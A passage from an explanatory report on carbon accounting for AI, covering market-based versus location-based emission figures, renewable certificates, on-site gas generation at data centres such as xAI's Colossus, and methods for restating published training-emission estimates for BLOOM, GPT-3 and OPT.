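Meta also publishes both figures for individual models. Its model card for Llama 3.1, a family of open models released in 2024, lists these training emissions:

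| Llama 3.1 model | Chip-hours | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.46 million | 420 t | 0 t |
| 70B | 7.0 million | 2,040 t | 0 t |
| 405B | 30.84 million | 8,930 t | 0 t |

The numbers in the model names are billions of parameters. The largest model took 21 times as much chip time as the smallest, but the market-based figure is zero for both, and would be zero even if the energy estimate were wrong. Meta's estimate covers only the chips. Scaling it up by the Brookhaven node's ratio of 1.41 would raise the 405B model's location-based figure to about 12,600 tonnes.

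The 8,930 tonnes for this one model is more than six times Meta's market-based Scope 2 total for the whole of 2024.

Meta seems to have calculated its location-based figures with a national average rather than the factor for the grid where it trained the models. Multiplying 30.84 million chip-hours by 700 watts gives 21,588 MWh, so the reported emissions work out to about 414 grams per kilowatt-hour of chip energy, including PUE. The card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, lists location-based emissions of 1,354 tonnes for the Scout model and 645 for Maverick, and market-based emissions of zero for both. The same calculation gives 387 grams. If the PUE was 1.1, the grid factors were about 376 and 352 grams, very close to two of the EPA's US averages, 373 and 350.

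Few developers disclose even this much. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives about 2.8 million chip-hours for training but no emissions. An outsider can make a rough location-based estimate from that figure by assuming which grid supplied the power, but can't make a market-based estimate without knowing the operator's contracts.

### Whether the contracts add clean power

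The most common objection to certificates is that buying them does little to reduce emissions. An existing wind farm earns most of its income from selling electricity. At invented prices of $35 per MWh for power and $2 per MWh for unbundled certificates, the certificates would add less than 6% to its income, and it would keep running without them. The buyer could still report zero emissions for 1,200 MWh by spending $2,400. Patterson argues in the SIGARCH post that unbundled certificates have a negligible effect on emissions and are unlikely to lead to investment beyond what developers had already planned.

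Microsoft now largely agrees. ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* quotes the company calling the certificates it stopped using "non-additional", meaning that the clean power would have existed anyway. Microsoft says it would rather spend the money on new capacity.

One objection, raised in a shareholder proposal at Meta that the investor network PRI lists, is that certificates do not generally result in new renewable capacity. This objection is strong against unbundled certificates but weaker against long-term contracts, which make up most of Meta's purchases. It therefore applies more to Amazon and Microsoft than to Meta and Google. In 2023, unbundled certificates covered 58% of Amazon's energy and 53% of Microsoft's, but only 6% of Meta's and none of Google's, according to Financial Times figures in the SIGARCH post. Meta's market-based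 electricity emissions were almost exactly zero, with nearly all of its clean power bundled.

In Computer Weekly, the advocacy group Kairos Fellowship accuses Google of using clean energy bought elsewhere "to obscure real emissions" by reporting only market-based figures. Google disputes the group's findings. Alphabet's 2025 schedules include both market-based and location-based totals, so the complaint applies more to a company's headline claims than to its accounts.

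Defenders point to the clean-power capacity that long-term contracts help to build. Google signed agreements for more than 12 GW of new clean energy in 2025 alone, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), and Harder reports that Meta has contracted more than 30 GW. However, data centres are opening before the plants that are supposed to match them. Less than half of Meta's contracted capacity is generating power so far, and S&P Global (2026) says that about half of Microsoft's is still in planning.

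The other defence of the market-based method is that neither method traces electricity. Power from every plant on a grid mixes, so nobody can show which plant supplied a given server, and the location-based method is also a convention for sharing out emissions. The market-based method records what a company bought. Without it, a company that paid for a large wind farm would see almost no change in its reported emissions and would have little reason to buy clean power beyond what its own grid supplied. Patterson criticises unbundled certificates but considers it important that companies can lower their reported emissions through purchases.

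I think the defence succeeds for the method's purpose of describing purchasing. It does not justify presenting a market-based figure as the emissions of the power plants that ran while a model trained.

### Hourly matching and its cost

Hourly matching deals with the timing problem in the West Virginia example, and Google has gone furthest towards it. In 2025 it began using granular certificates, which record the hour of generation, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. Alphabet buys these certificates both on the open market and through its long-term agreements. Redburn, Burpee and Maynard report that draft GHG Protocol rules from October 2025 would require hourly matching for market-based claims.

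The main evidence that hourly matching cuts emissions further than annual matching comes from models of the power system. In *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies*, Xu, Ricks and colleagues (2024) modelled which plants are worth building as demand and prices change. Annual matching left long-run emissions almost the same as with no purchases. Buyers chose the cheapest wind and solar, which investors would mostly have built anyway, and the extra supply made similar projects less profitable. Buyers matching every hour also had to pay for power at night and in calm weather. This supported storage and plants such as geothermal ones, which the market alone would not have built, and emissions fell substantially, though at a higher cost.

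Riepin and Brown (2024) studied several European countries in *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* and found that hourly matching lowered emissions for both the buyer and the rest of the system. Matching 90% to 95% of consumption hour by hour with wind, solar and batteries cost only a little more than annual matching. Beyond that, the cost rose steeply unless long-duration storage or clean plants that can run on demand were available.

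These results depend on the assumption that cheap wind and solar projects would be built without the contract. If a developer cannot get a loan without a guaranteed buyer, an annual-matching contract adds more clean power than the models predict. It may add less where the obstacle is a grid connection, because one company's project may take another's place in the queue. Clancy reports that Meta attributes delays in clean energy projects to long queues for grid connections and permits.

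The objection about cost is strongest for the last few percent and for small buyers, who may respond to a stricter rule by buying nothing. Amazon and Meta helped found the Emissions First Partnership in 2022, which favours crediting purchases by the emissions they avoid, wherever the plant is. Under that approach, a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid would earn more credit than one beside a data centre in California. Google has built its energy strategy around hourly matching, so companies on both sides have a stake in which rule is adopted.

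### Which figure suits which comparison

Market-based figures are the wrong way to compare the computing behind two models, as the column of zeros for Llama shows. Energy use is the most direct comparison, and a carbon comparison should apply the same grid factor to both models.

The location-based figure suits comparisons of places where a model could run, because it shows how clean each grid is on average. Estimating the effect of moving the work to a different grid requires a marginal factor. The market-based figure suits comparisons of how companies buy power, provided that it comes with the share of unbundled certificates. An hourly, local figure is better still, but few companies publish one.

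A business that reports a purchased AI service in its Scope 3 emissions can use its supplier's market-based figure, with the location-based figure beside it. It should not compare the market-based figure with another supplier's location-based estimate. At Alphabet's 2025 factors, a median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours and emits about 0.015 grams by the market-based method or 0.083 grams by the location-based method. The chat exchange in Llopis-Garcia's method uses 0.10 watt-hours and emits about 0.05 grams at the world average. If Gemini's market-based figure is compared with that estimate, the Gemini prompt seems to emit less than a third as much as the chat exchange, although it uses 2.4 times the electricity.

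## Accounting for on-site generation

A data centre that builds its own power plant changes the source of its electricity, whereas a clean-power contract changes a company's accounts but not the plants that supply its servers. On-site generation, also called behind-the-meter generation, supplies the site directly, so a grid average does not describe it. Using that average can overstate or understate emissions, depending on whether the plant emits less or more per kilowatt-hour than the grid.

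Most estimates of data-centre emissions assume that on-site generators run only in power cuts. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) treats data-centre emissions as mainly indirect and mentions direct emissions only from backup systems. Guidi and colleagues assign each large American site the generation mix of its balancing authority. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) applies regional marginal factors to every data centre announced up to 2030, a group that almost certainly includes sites planned around private gas plants. It attributes about 97% of the projected growth in emissions from 2024 to 2030 to the scale of construction and 3% to location. Neither figure would reflect a move from grid power to private turbines, because each site keeps its region's 2023 factor.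 The error is probably smaller than it would be with average factors, since the marginal plant in much of the United States also burns gas.

### From fuel to an emission factor

Natural gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide for every million British thermal units (Btu) of heat it contains. A plant's heat rate is the amount of fuel it needs to generate one MWh. Multiplying the two gives the emission factor:

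emission factor = heat rate × carbon content of the fuel

A simple-cycle turbine burns gas to spin a generator and releases the hot exhaust. At a heat rate of 10 million Btu per MWh, it emits 530 kg of CO2 per MWh. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it needs about 6.8 million Btu per MWh and emits about 360 kg. One MWh equals 3.412 million Btu, so the simple-cycle turbine turns 34% of the fuel's heat into electricity and the combined-cycle plant turns 50%.

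Reciprocating engines, in which burning gas drives pistons, fall between the two. Fuel cells convert gas to electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it, but they still emit its carbon as carbon dioxide. The table uses typical heat rates for both engines and fuel cells.

| Plant | Heat rate (million Btu/MWh) | Emission factor | Emissions from 1,200 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 10 | 530 g/kWh | 636 t |
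| Reciprocating engine | 8.5 | about 450 g/kWh | 541 t |
| Fuel cell | 7 | about 370 g/kWh | 445 t |
| Combined-cycle plant | 6.8 | about 360 g/kWh | 432 t |

The average American gas plant emits about 435 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, which corresponds to a heat rate of 8.2 million Btu per megawatt-hour. Using that average for a site that runs on simple-cycle turbines understates its emissions by 18%.

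Heat rates from manufacturers' brochures can understate emissions. They are usually based on the gas's "lower heating value", which excludes the heat in the exhaust's water vapour, while the 53 kg factor is based on the "higher heating value", which includes it. For natural gas the two differ by about 11%, so a turbine with a brochure heat rate of 9.6 has a rate of about 10.7 on the higher heating value and emits 565 grams per kilowatt-hour rather than 509. Brochure rates also assume full load, and a turbine running at half load burns noticeably more gas per MWh.

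An operator can avoid these assumptions by reading the gas meter. If the turbines burned 12,000 million Btu, they emitted 636 tonnes, whatever their heat rate. That total already includes emissions from the energy used for cooling and lost in the building's power equipment, so no PUE adjustment is needed.

### Methane

These factors count only emissions from combustion. Some gas leaks from wells and pipelines before it reaches the plant, and methane warms the climate about 30 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over 100 years. A simple-cycle turbine burns about 193 kg of methane per MWh. Upstream leaks equal to 1.5% of that would add 2.9 kg of methane, or about 87 kg of CO2e, and raise the factor from 530 to 617 kg per MWh. The same leakage rate would raise the combined-cycle plant's factor from 360 to about 420. Over 20 years, methane warms the climate about 80 times as much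 as carbon dioxide, which would raise the simple-cycle turbine's factor to about 760.

Methane leakage rates vary widely between gas fields, so an estimate should state the rate and time horizon it uses. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* compares coal and gas over both horizons. Coal remains the worse fuel, but the gap narrows once the comparison includes methane.

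Reciprocating engines also let some methane through unburnt. If 2% of the fuel escaped this way, the engine in the table would emit about 540 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour instead of 450 and lose its advantage over the simple-cycle turbine.

### Blending on-site and grid power

Many sites use both their own plant and the grid. Their emission factor is the average of the sources, weighted by how much electricity each supplies:

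blended factor = Σ (share of electricity × emission factor)

If 60% of the example's 1,200 MWh of facility energy comes from on-site simple-cycle turbines at 530 grams per kWh, and 40% from the grid at the American average of 350 grams, the blended factor is 0.6 × 530 + 0.4 × 350 = 458 grams per kWh, and emissions are 550 tonnes. Applying the grid average to all of the energy would give 420 tonnes. The table repeats the calculation for other plants and grids.

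| On-site plant (60%) | Grid (40%) | Grid average applied to everything | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | United States, 350 g/kWh | 420 t | 550 t |
| Combined-cycle plant | United States, 350 g/kWh | 420 t | 427 t |
| Simple-cycle turbine | Quebec, 26.5 g/kWh | 32 t | 394 t |
| Simple-cycle turbine | West Virginia, 840 g/kWh | 1,008 t | 785 t |

When a data center generates power on-site with a combined-cycle gas plant, accounting for that plant barely changes the emissions estimate on an average American grid. In Quebec, using the grid's average emission factor instead misses more than nine-tenths of the emissions. In West Virginia, it overstates them, because the gas turbines emit less than the coal plants they replace.

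The on-site and grid shares must be shares of energy supplied, not capacity. A site with 300 MW of turbines and a 200 MW grid connection has 60% of its capacity on site, but its turbines may supply anything from none to all of its electricity.

Life-cycle factors can also be blended. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* uses 537 grams for gas and 281 for an even mix of gas and low-carbon power, which implies about 25 grams for the low-carbon power. The 537 includes fuel supply and the 530 for a simple-cycle turbine does not, yet the two are almost the same, so the size of a gas factor is a poor guide to what it covers.

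*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) blends on-site and grid emission factors for whole states. On-site gas raises the factor for Tennessee's AI data centres from the grid average of 330 grams per kilowatt-hour to 512. To produce that increase, turbines emitting 530 grams per kilowatt-hour must supply about 91% of the data centres' electricity, while turbines emitting 600 grams must supply about two-thirds. The paper also finds that on-site gas keeps the data centres' factors in Texas and Mississippi nearly flat while the state grids get cleaner.

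### Solar panels and batteries

On-site solar usually causes an error in the opposite direction. For example, the invented grid from the section on emission factors emits 300 grams per kilowatt-hour in twelve sunny hours and 500 in the other twelve, for an average of 420. The 1,200 MWh workload runs at constant power. On-site panels supply all 600 MWh it uses in the sunny hours and charge a battery that delivers another 200 MWh at night. The grid supplies the remaining 400 MWh.

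- Applying the grid average to all 1,200 MWh gives 504 tonnes.
- Blending at annual averages, with solar at zero, gives 168 tonnes.
- Using the night-time factor for the grid power gives 200 tonnes.

The grid-average emission factor is two and a half times too high, while the annual blended factor is too low because the site buys from the grid only at night, when the grid's emissions are highest.

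Electricity from a battery takes the emission factor of whatever charged it, adjusted for losses. At a round-trip efficiency of 85%, delivering 200 MWh requires 235 MWh of charging. The loss adds no combustion emissions if the battery charges from solar power. If simple-cycle turbines did the charging, the 200 MWh would carry 125 tonnes of emissions, compared with 106 if losses were ignored.

A life-cycle estimate also counts emissions from manufacturing the panels. *Optimizing Microgrid Composition for Sustainable Data Centers* (2025), which simulates on-site wind, solar and batteries in Berkeley and Houston, assumes 630 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt of panels. If each kilowatt generates 1,700 kWh a year for 25 years, or 42,500 kWh in total, that is about 15 grams per kWh. The figure doubles to 30 grams at an isolated site that wastes half the output. *AI Data Centers and Power System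 Sustainability* (2026) gives 26 grams per kWh for solar and labels the figure operational, but it is almost certainly a life-cycle figure because panels emit nothing as they run.

The same paper puts California's average at roughly 60 grams per kilowatt-hour around midday in early March 2026, when solar supplied about 60% of the power. A Californian data centre that runs on its own panels at noon therefore saves only about 34 grams per kilowatt-hour in an average-based footprint. Most of the benefit comes from the power its battery delivers after dark.

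### The Scope 1 trap

Under the GHG Protocol, emissions from an on-site plant are Scope 1 if the data-centre operator owns or controls the plant. If another company owns and runs the plant and sells the power to the operator, the emissions are the operator's Scope 2, even though the plant is on site.

If the operator of the site with 60% on-site gas owns its turbines, the 382 tonnes they emit in generating 720 MWh count as Scope 1. The 480 MWh from the grid adds 168 tonnes of location-based Scope 2. An analyst who collects only Scope 2 figures records 168 of the 550 tonnes. Dividing that by all 1,200 MWh gives 140 grams per kilowatt-hour, which makes the site look much cleaner than its grid. This figure falls as the operator replaces more grid power with gas, and a site that runs entirely on its own turbines has no Scope 2 emissions.

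Comparisons of technology companies often use Scope 2 alone, as the table of company reports in the previous section does. These comparisons become less reliable as the companies build their own power plants. Adding all of Scope 1 solves this for a company, but not for a single site or model, because a company's Scope 1 also includes its vehicles and the boilers in its other buildings.

If a third party owns the turbines, the operator's location-based Scope 2 emissions should be 550 tonnes, using the turbines' emission factor for the power they supply. Applying the grid average to the whole site gives 420 tonnes. The market-based figure could be lower still, because certificates can reduce Scope 2 but not Scope 1.

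*Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (Shimel, 2026) reports that Microsoft has signed a 20-year agreement for power from a gas plant of up to 2.67 GW that Chevron plans in West Texas. Chevron had not made its final investment decision when it announced the deal. If Chevron owns and runs the plant, the emissions will be Chevron's Scope 1 and Microsoft's Scope 2, whereas emissions from an identical plant owned by Microsoft would be Microsoft's Scope 1.

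### Generator losses and exported power

A generator's heat rate already accounts for the fuel the generator wastes. An inefficient generator does not raise a building's PUE, and adding its waste heat to the PUE would count that waste twice.

Generators also use some of their own output, for example to compress gas and cool the incoming air. If this takes 3% of output, the plant must generate 1,237 MWh to deliver 1,200, and its emissions rise from 636 to 656 tonnes. The correction is unnecessary if the heat rate is stated per MWh delivered, or if the data centre's meter already records this use as overhead.

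Some sites sell surplus power to the grid. If the turbines generate 1,500 MWh and the data centre uses 1,200 MWh, an operator that owns the turbines reports all 795 tonnes of their emissions in Scope 1. The workload's share is still 636 tonnes, and the other 159 tonnes belong to the exported power. Under the GHG Protocol, the operator may not subtract the grid emissions that its exports displaced.

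Suppose a site's solar panels generate 1,200 MWh over a year, equal to its consumption, but the site uses only 400 MWh directly, exports 800 MWh by day and buys 800 MWh back at night. Its net purchases are zero, but the GHG Protocol counts gross purchases. At the hypothetical grid's average of 420 grams per kWh, the site's location-based emissions are 336 tonnes.

### xAI's turbines

The largest operating example belongs to xAI, which runs two main data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. As of May 2026, turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, were the only source of power for Colossus 2, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Cleanview tracks energy and data-centre projects through permits and satellite images. An estimate using Tennessee's grid factor for Colossus 2 would have been based on power plants that supplied none of its electricity.

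The permitted, installed and running capacities of xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi are three different numbers. In its *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality treated trailer-mounted turbines as "mobile" and "temporary" if each stayed less than twelve months, and it let xAI run them without air permits. In March 2026 the state permitted 41 permanent turbines, which are separate from the trailer-mounted ones. The table combines Cleanview's figures with those in Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

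| Date | Temporary turbines on site | Their capacity | Permanent turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 27 | 495 MW | none permitted |
| Mid-May 2026 | about 59 | about 1,300 MW | 41 permitted (about 1,200 MW), none installed |
| July 2026 | 69 | about 1,775 MW | 41 permitted, at least 27 under construction |

In May, all the installed turbines were temporary and the permitted ones did not yet exist. xAI has agreed to retire the temporary units as the permanent ones start up, so adding the two totals for July, which gives almost 3 GW, would overstate the planned capacity. Outsiders also struggled to count the exempt turbines. Civil rights and environmental groups that sued in April over the lack of permits believed there were 33, the regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.

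Not all installed turbines run. Early in 2026, Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reported that a visual investigation had confirmed that more than a dozen of the 27 turbines were operating. A site with no grid connection also needs spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance.

Permit figures can be used to check the emission factor. Oil & Gas Watch's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans massive power plant south of Memphis for supercomputer* (2026) reports that the permanent plant would have a capacity of up to 1,240 MW and emit over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Running all year at that capacity, it would generate 10.9 million MWh. If the figure is in short tons (907 kg), the emission factor is about 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to the 530 grams for a simple-cycle turbine.

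WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution* reports an estimate for the temporary fleet by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the lawsuit over the turbines. The Center expects 59 turbines with a total capacity of 1.4 GW to emit 7 to 8 million tons of CO2e a year, which works out to about 520 to 590 grams per kWh if those are American tons, or 570 to 650 if they are metric. The estimate assumes that the turbines run full time, which affects the total more than the choice of ton does. At 530 grams per kWh, the July fleet of 1,775 MW would emit 8.2 million tonnes a year at full output and 4.9 million at 60%.

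The 1,200 MWh example would emit 636 tonnes on such turbines, compared with 396 at Tennessee's grid average of 330 grams.

Colossus 1 uses both grid power and on-site turbines. Cleanview puts its grid supply at 300 MW and its remaining turbines at about 198 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates its IT power at 340 MW, so at a PUE of 1.20 the site would draw about 408 MW at full load. If the grid supplied its full 300 MW, the turbines would cover the other 26% and the blended factor would be about 383 grams per kWh. If the turbines ran at full capacity instead, they would cover 49% and the factor would be about 427. The grid average therefore understates the site's emission factor by 14% to 23%.

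Both sites' emission factors can change within a year. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), Elon Musk said on 29 November that Colossus 2 is getting a grid connection of almost 1 GW from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional utility. The utility has not confirmed the size. Even if the connection arrives as described, most of Colossus 2's electricity in 2026 will have come from turbines.

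Assigning the emissions to scopes is harder. xAI has rented many of its turbines, and SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy about $2 billion worth of mobile units. Under the GHG Protocol, companies can define control by who operates a machine or by who bears its financial risks. Under the financial definition, buying a rented turbine can move its emissions into SpaceX's Scope 1 even if it burns the same amount of gas. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, so the emissions from that capacity would ordinarily fall in Anthropic's Scope 3.

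### Large sites in Texas

Amazon has bought the site of GW Ranch, a planned campus in West Texas, and is paying for the gas plant that will serve it. Shimel reports that the air permit allows up to 7.65 GW of gas generation and roughly 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and that none of the generation was running as of August 2026. At full output all year, this would be about 490 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The permit sets maximums, and the current plan is for just over 5 GW of gas, batteries and solar by 2031. The campus will start without a grid connection, so the Texas grid average will not apply to it at first.

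At Goodnight, a campus in the Texas Panhandle where Google is the main tenant, the developer Crusoe has applied to build a 933 MW gas plant for two buildings. Four others would use grid power. An average emission factor for the campus would be too low for a model run in the first two buildings and probably too high for one run in the others. Crusoe has also applied to connect 265 MW of wind capacity. Google says it has not signed a contract for power from Crusoe.

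The solar farms at gas-powered sites tend to be small relative to the load. GW Ranch's developer proposes 750 MW of panels, which would supply about 4% of a constant 5 GW load if they averaged a quarter of their capacity. At Colossus 1, a 100 MW solar project under construction would supply about 5% of the electricity the site uses at full load if it averaged a fifth of its capacity.

### A nuclear plant on either side of the meter

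Amazon also bought a data-centre campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, intending to take power directly from the plant. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected an agreement to expand the direct supply, which pushed such deals onto the grid side of the meter, according to *Nuclear, SMR & Behind-the-Meter Power Deals for AI Data Centers* (2026).

The footprint of electricity from the same reactor can depend on whether it is delivered directly or through the grid. With a direct connection, the example's 1,200 MWh has a combustion factor of zero. If it passes through the grid, the location-based method applies the average factor for PJM, the regional grid, and gives about 410 tonnes. Under the market-based method, certificates from the plant can bring that figure back to zero.

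The direct supply can still raise emissions elsewhere. If gas plants have to replace the power that the reactor used to send to other customers, emissions rise by 522 tonnes, the same amount as in the earlier example of a marginal factor.

### How much on-site capacity exists

In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas, the chief executive of Cleanview, counted 59 American data centres with about 90 GW of planned on-site capacity as of mid-2026. Only about 2 GW was operating, and xAI owned three-quarters of that. Another 1.2% of the total was under construction and 36% had permits, while the rest had only been announced or was in early planning. Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of 2026.

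The planned total is growing much faster than the operating one. In February, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 data centres and 56 GW. Cleanview's tracker, which is undated but later, lists 126.6 GW across 116 plants. Equipment from the five largest manufacturers accounts for about 2.7 GW operating and 4.3 GW under construction.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, counts 75 GW of binding orders for on-site equipment to power AI, about 20 GW of which came in the second quarter of 2026. A binding order is stronger evidence than an announcement that a plant will exist, but it does not show where the equipment will run or for how many hours. Estimates of current emissions should use operating capacity, which is itself an upper limit on actual generation.

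## Judging whether two published figures can be compared

Published carbon figures for AI can differ because one system used more electricity, because it ran in a less efficient building or on a dirtier grid, or because the estimators counted different things. To separate these causes, an analyst can restate the figures as if both workloads had run in the same building on the same grid, then try to explain the remaining difference.

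### The restating procedure

Start by writing down five facts about each figure:

1. What the emissions are for, which life-cycle analysts call the functional unit. It could be one training run, a whole research project, a prompt or a response of a certain length.
2. Which energy the estimator counted (the chips, the servers, idle machines or the whole facility), and whether the total also covers making the hardware.
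3. The PUE the estimator applied, or 1 if they applied none.
4. The emission factor, with its area and year.
5. Whether that factor is location-based or market-based.

Multiplying the energy, the PUE and the factor should reproduce the published total. If it doesn't, one of the entries is wrong or the total includes something else. When the terms do multiply out, this formula restates the total:

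C′ = C × (PUE′ ÷ PUE) × (EF′ ÷ EF)

C is the published figure, PUE and EF are the values behind it, and the primed terms are the values chosen for the comparison. IT energy is the same in both cases, so it cancels, and the formula works even if the estimator never published an energy figure. For example, the 1,000 MWh workload emits 403 tonnes at a PUE of 1.09 and 370 grams per kilowatt-hour. Restated at 1.20 and 483 grams, it emits 403 × 1.101 × 1.305, or about 580 tonnes, the same result as recalculating from the 1,000 MWh.

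Once both figures use the same PUE and emission factor, their ratio equals the ratio of the two IT energies as the estimators counted them. The choice of common values doesn't affect this ratio, so the easiest approach is to leave one figure unchanged and recalculate the other using the first figure's PUE and emission factor. The recalculated total is hypothetical, so it can be used to compare computing but not to report actual emissions.

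### When the formula gives a wrong answer

The formula scales all of C, so it gives the wrong result if part of C did not come from the data centre's electricity. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, put BLOOM's training at 50.5 tonnes, of which 11.2 came from manufacturing the equipment. Scaling all 50.5 tonnes from the French grid's 57 grams to the 429 grams used in GPT-3's estimate gives 380 tonnes. But manufacturing emissions don't depend on where the servers run, so only the other 39.3 tonnes should be scaled. Adding the 11.2 tonnes back then gives 307.

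A market-based total of zero, such as those Meta reports for its Llama models, cannot be restated because the formula divides by the original factor, which is zero. The comparison has to use the location-based total or the energy figure instead.

Averages over several sites cause a subtler error. Suppose a company splits a workload equally between a site with a PUE of 1.1 on a grid that emits 100 grams per kilowatt-hour and one with a PUE of 1.5 on a grid that emits 700. Each kilowatt-hour of IT energy causes 580 grams of emissions on average, but multiplying the average PUE of 1.3 by the average grid factor of 400 grams gives 520. An analyst who divides the company's total by those two averages to restate it with a different PUE and grid factor gets a result 12% too high.

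Changing the PUE also cannot account for energy that the estimator left out. If one figure covers only the chips and the other covers whole servers, the mismatch remains after the adjustment, and the calculation gives no sign of it.

### BLOOM and GPT-3

Rottenberg and colleagues reprint a table of training footprints from Luccioni and colleagues, who first posted their paper in November 2022. The table lists GPT-3 at 1,287 MWh and 502 tonnes, and BLOOM at 433 MWh and 25 tonnes, so GPT-3 used about three times the energy and produced 20 times the emissions.

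The GPT-3 figures of 1,287 MWh and 502 tonnes do not match, because the energy figure includes data-centre overhead and the emissions figure does not. Luccioni and colleagues divided the emissions by a PUE of 1.1 to remove the overhead but left the energy unchanged. The energy that matches 502 tonnes is 1,170 MWh. BLOOM's 433 MWh also excludes overhead, so GPT-3 used 2.7 times as much energy on a comparable basis. Its grid emission factor was 7.5 times as high (429 against 57 g CO2e/kWh), and together the two differences make its emissions 20 times as high.

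| Basis of comparison | GPT-3 | BLOOM | GPT-3 ÷ BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions without PUE, own grids | 502 t | 25 t | 20 |
| Emissions with PUE, own grids | 552 t | 30 t | 18 |
| Emissions, both at PUE 1.1 and 429 g/kWh | 552 t | 204 t | 2.7 |
| Energy as the table prints it | 1,287 MWh | 433 MWh | 3.0 |
| Energy, neither with PUE | 1,170 MWh | 433 MWh | 2.7 |

Most of the twentyfold gap therefore comes from the difference in carbon intensity between France's largely nuclear electricity and the US average that Patterson and colleagues assumed for GPT-3. The restated ratio of 2.7 does not depend on that assumption.

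The 2.7 ratio still comes from figures with different energy boundaries. OpenAI measured an average of 330 watts per chip for GPT-3, including each chip's share of the host processors, memory, fans and network cards. BLOOM's figure is 1.08 million chip-hours multiplied by the chip's rated 400 watts, and excludes the rest of the server.

Luccioni and colleagues also measured the part of the French cluster that trained BLOOM. With the servers off, its network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training added 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. The run used 384 chips for about 2,820 hours, so at a constant 200 kW it would have consumed 564 MWh. This narrows the gap with GPT-3's 1,287 MWh of facility energy to a factor of 2.3.

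The BLOOM paper's total of 690 MWh is too high because it adds the measured 91 kW of idle and infrastructure power to the chips' full rated power, instead of to the measured 109 kW they drew above idle. A chip's rated power already includes its idle draw, so the sum counts some electricity twice and comes to 245 kW, about a fifth more than the cluster drew. GPT-3 used 1.9 times as much energy as even the 690 MWh figure. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to hardware, since GPT-3 trained on Nvidia's V100 chips and BLOOM on the newer A100.

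The functional unit matters as much as the boundary. Both energy figures cover one final training run, but the project that produced BLOOM also trained smaller models and ran experiments, which brought its chip energy to 1,163 MWh. A reader who compared that figure with GPT-3's 1,170 MWh would wrongly conclude that the two models took about the same energy to train. The BLOOM paper seems to mix units in a similar way in its project total of 124 tonnes, which adds 73 tonnes of idle and manufacturing emissions for the whole project to the 50.5 tonnes for the final run. Adding them to the project's 66 tonnes of chip emissions would give about 140 tonnes.

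### A ranking that reverses

The same table includes OPT, a Meta model almost exactly the size of BLOOM. Multiplying its 324 MWh by 231 grams per kWh gives 75 tonnes, but the table lists 70. This 7% error doesn't affect the comparison.

*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first LLaMA models, recalculated emissions for BLOOM and OPT to compare them with its own models. On their own grids, BLOOM emitted 27 tonnes and OPT 82. At a PUE of 1.1 and 385 grams per kilowatt-hour for both, BLOOM comes to 183 tonnes and OPT to 137. The formula gives nearly the same results from the published totals and grid factors: 27 × 385 ÷ 57 is 182, and 82 × 385 ÷ 231 is 137.

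Training OPT used about a quarter less energy than training BLOOM but emitted more carbon dioxide. The energy comparison is more useful for choosing between training methods, while the emissions comparison is needed to assess the two projects' climate effects.

An outsider who does not know where a model trained can accidentally calculate its emissions for a different grid. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates missing data for many models and puts BLOOM at 220 tonnes, against published figures of 50 to 80 tonnes. The paper attributes the difference to its assumptions about location and electricity mix. Its estimate is close to the 204 tonnes that powering BLOOM's chips would have caused on an average American grid.

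### A gap that restating leaves open

*Carbontracker* (2020), which introduced a tool for logging training emissions, gave another estimate for GPT-3 of about 189 MWh with a PUE of 1.125. At the paper's American average of 449 grams per kWh, that is 85 tonnes, which it presented as an upper figure. Nine months later, Patterson and colleagues published an estimate of 552 tonnes. The difference has nothing to do with PUE or the grid.

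Recalculating the 85 tonnes with a PUE of 1.1 and 429 grams per kilowatt-hour gives 79 tonnes, which widens the gap slightly, to a factor of seven. The difference must therefore come from the energy figures. *Carbontracker* divided the number of operations in the training run by the chip's peak speed of 130 trillion per second, but OpenAI measured 24.6 trillion in practice, so the run took 5.3 times as long as estimated. The estimate also implies 250 watts per chip, while OpenAI measured 330 watts, or 1.32 times as much, when each chip's share of the server's power was included. Together, these two differences account for the factor of seven (5.3 × 1.32).

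Few comparisons can be explained this completely. This one can because both papers published their chip speed and power as well as their totals.

### A Gemini prompt and a Mistral response

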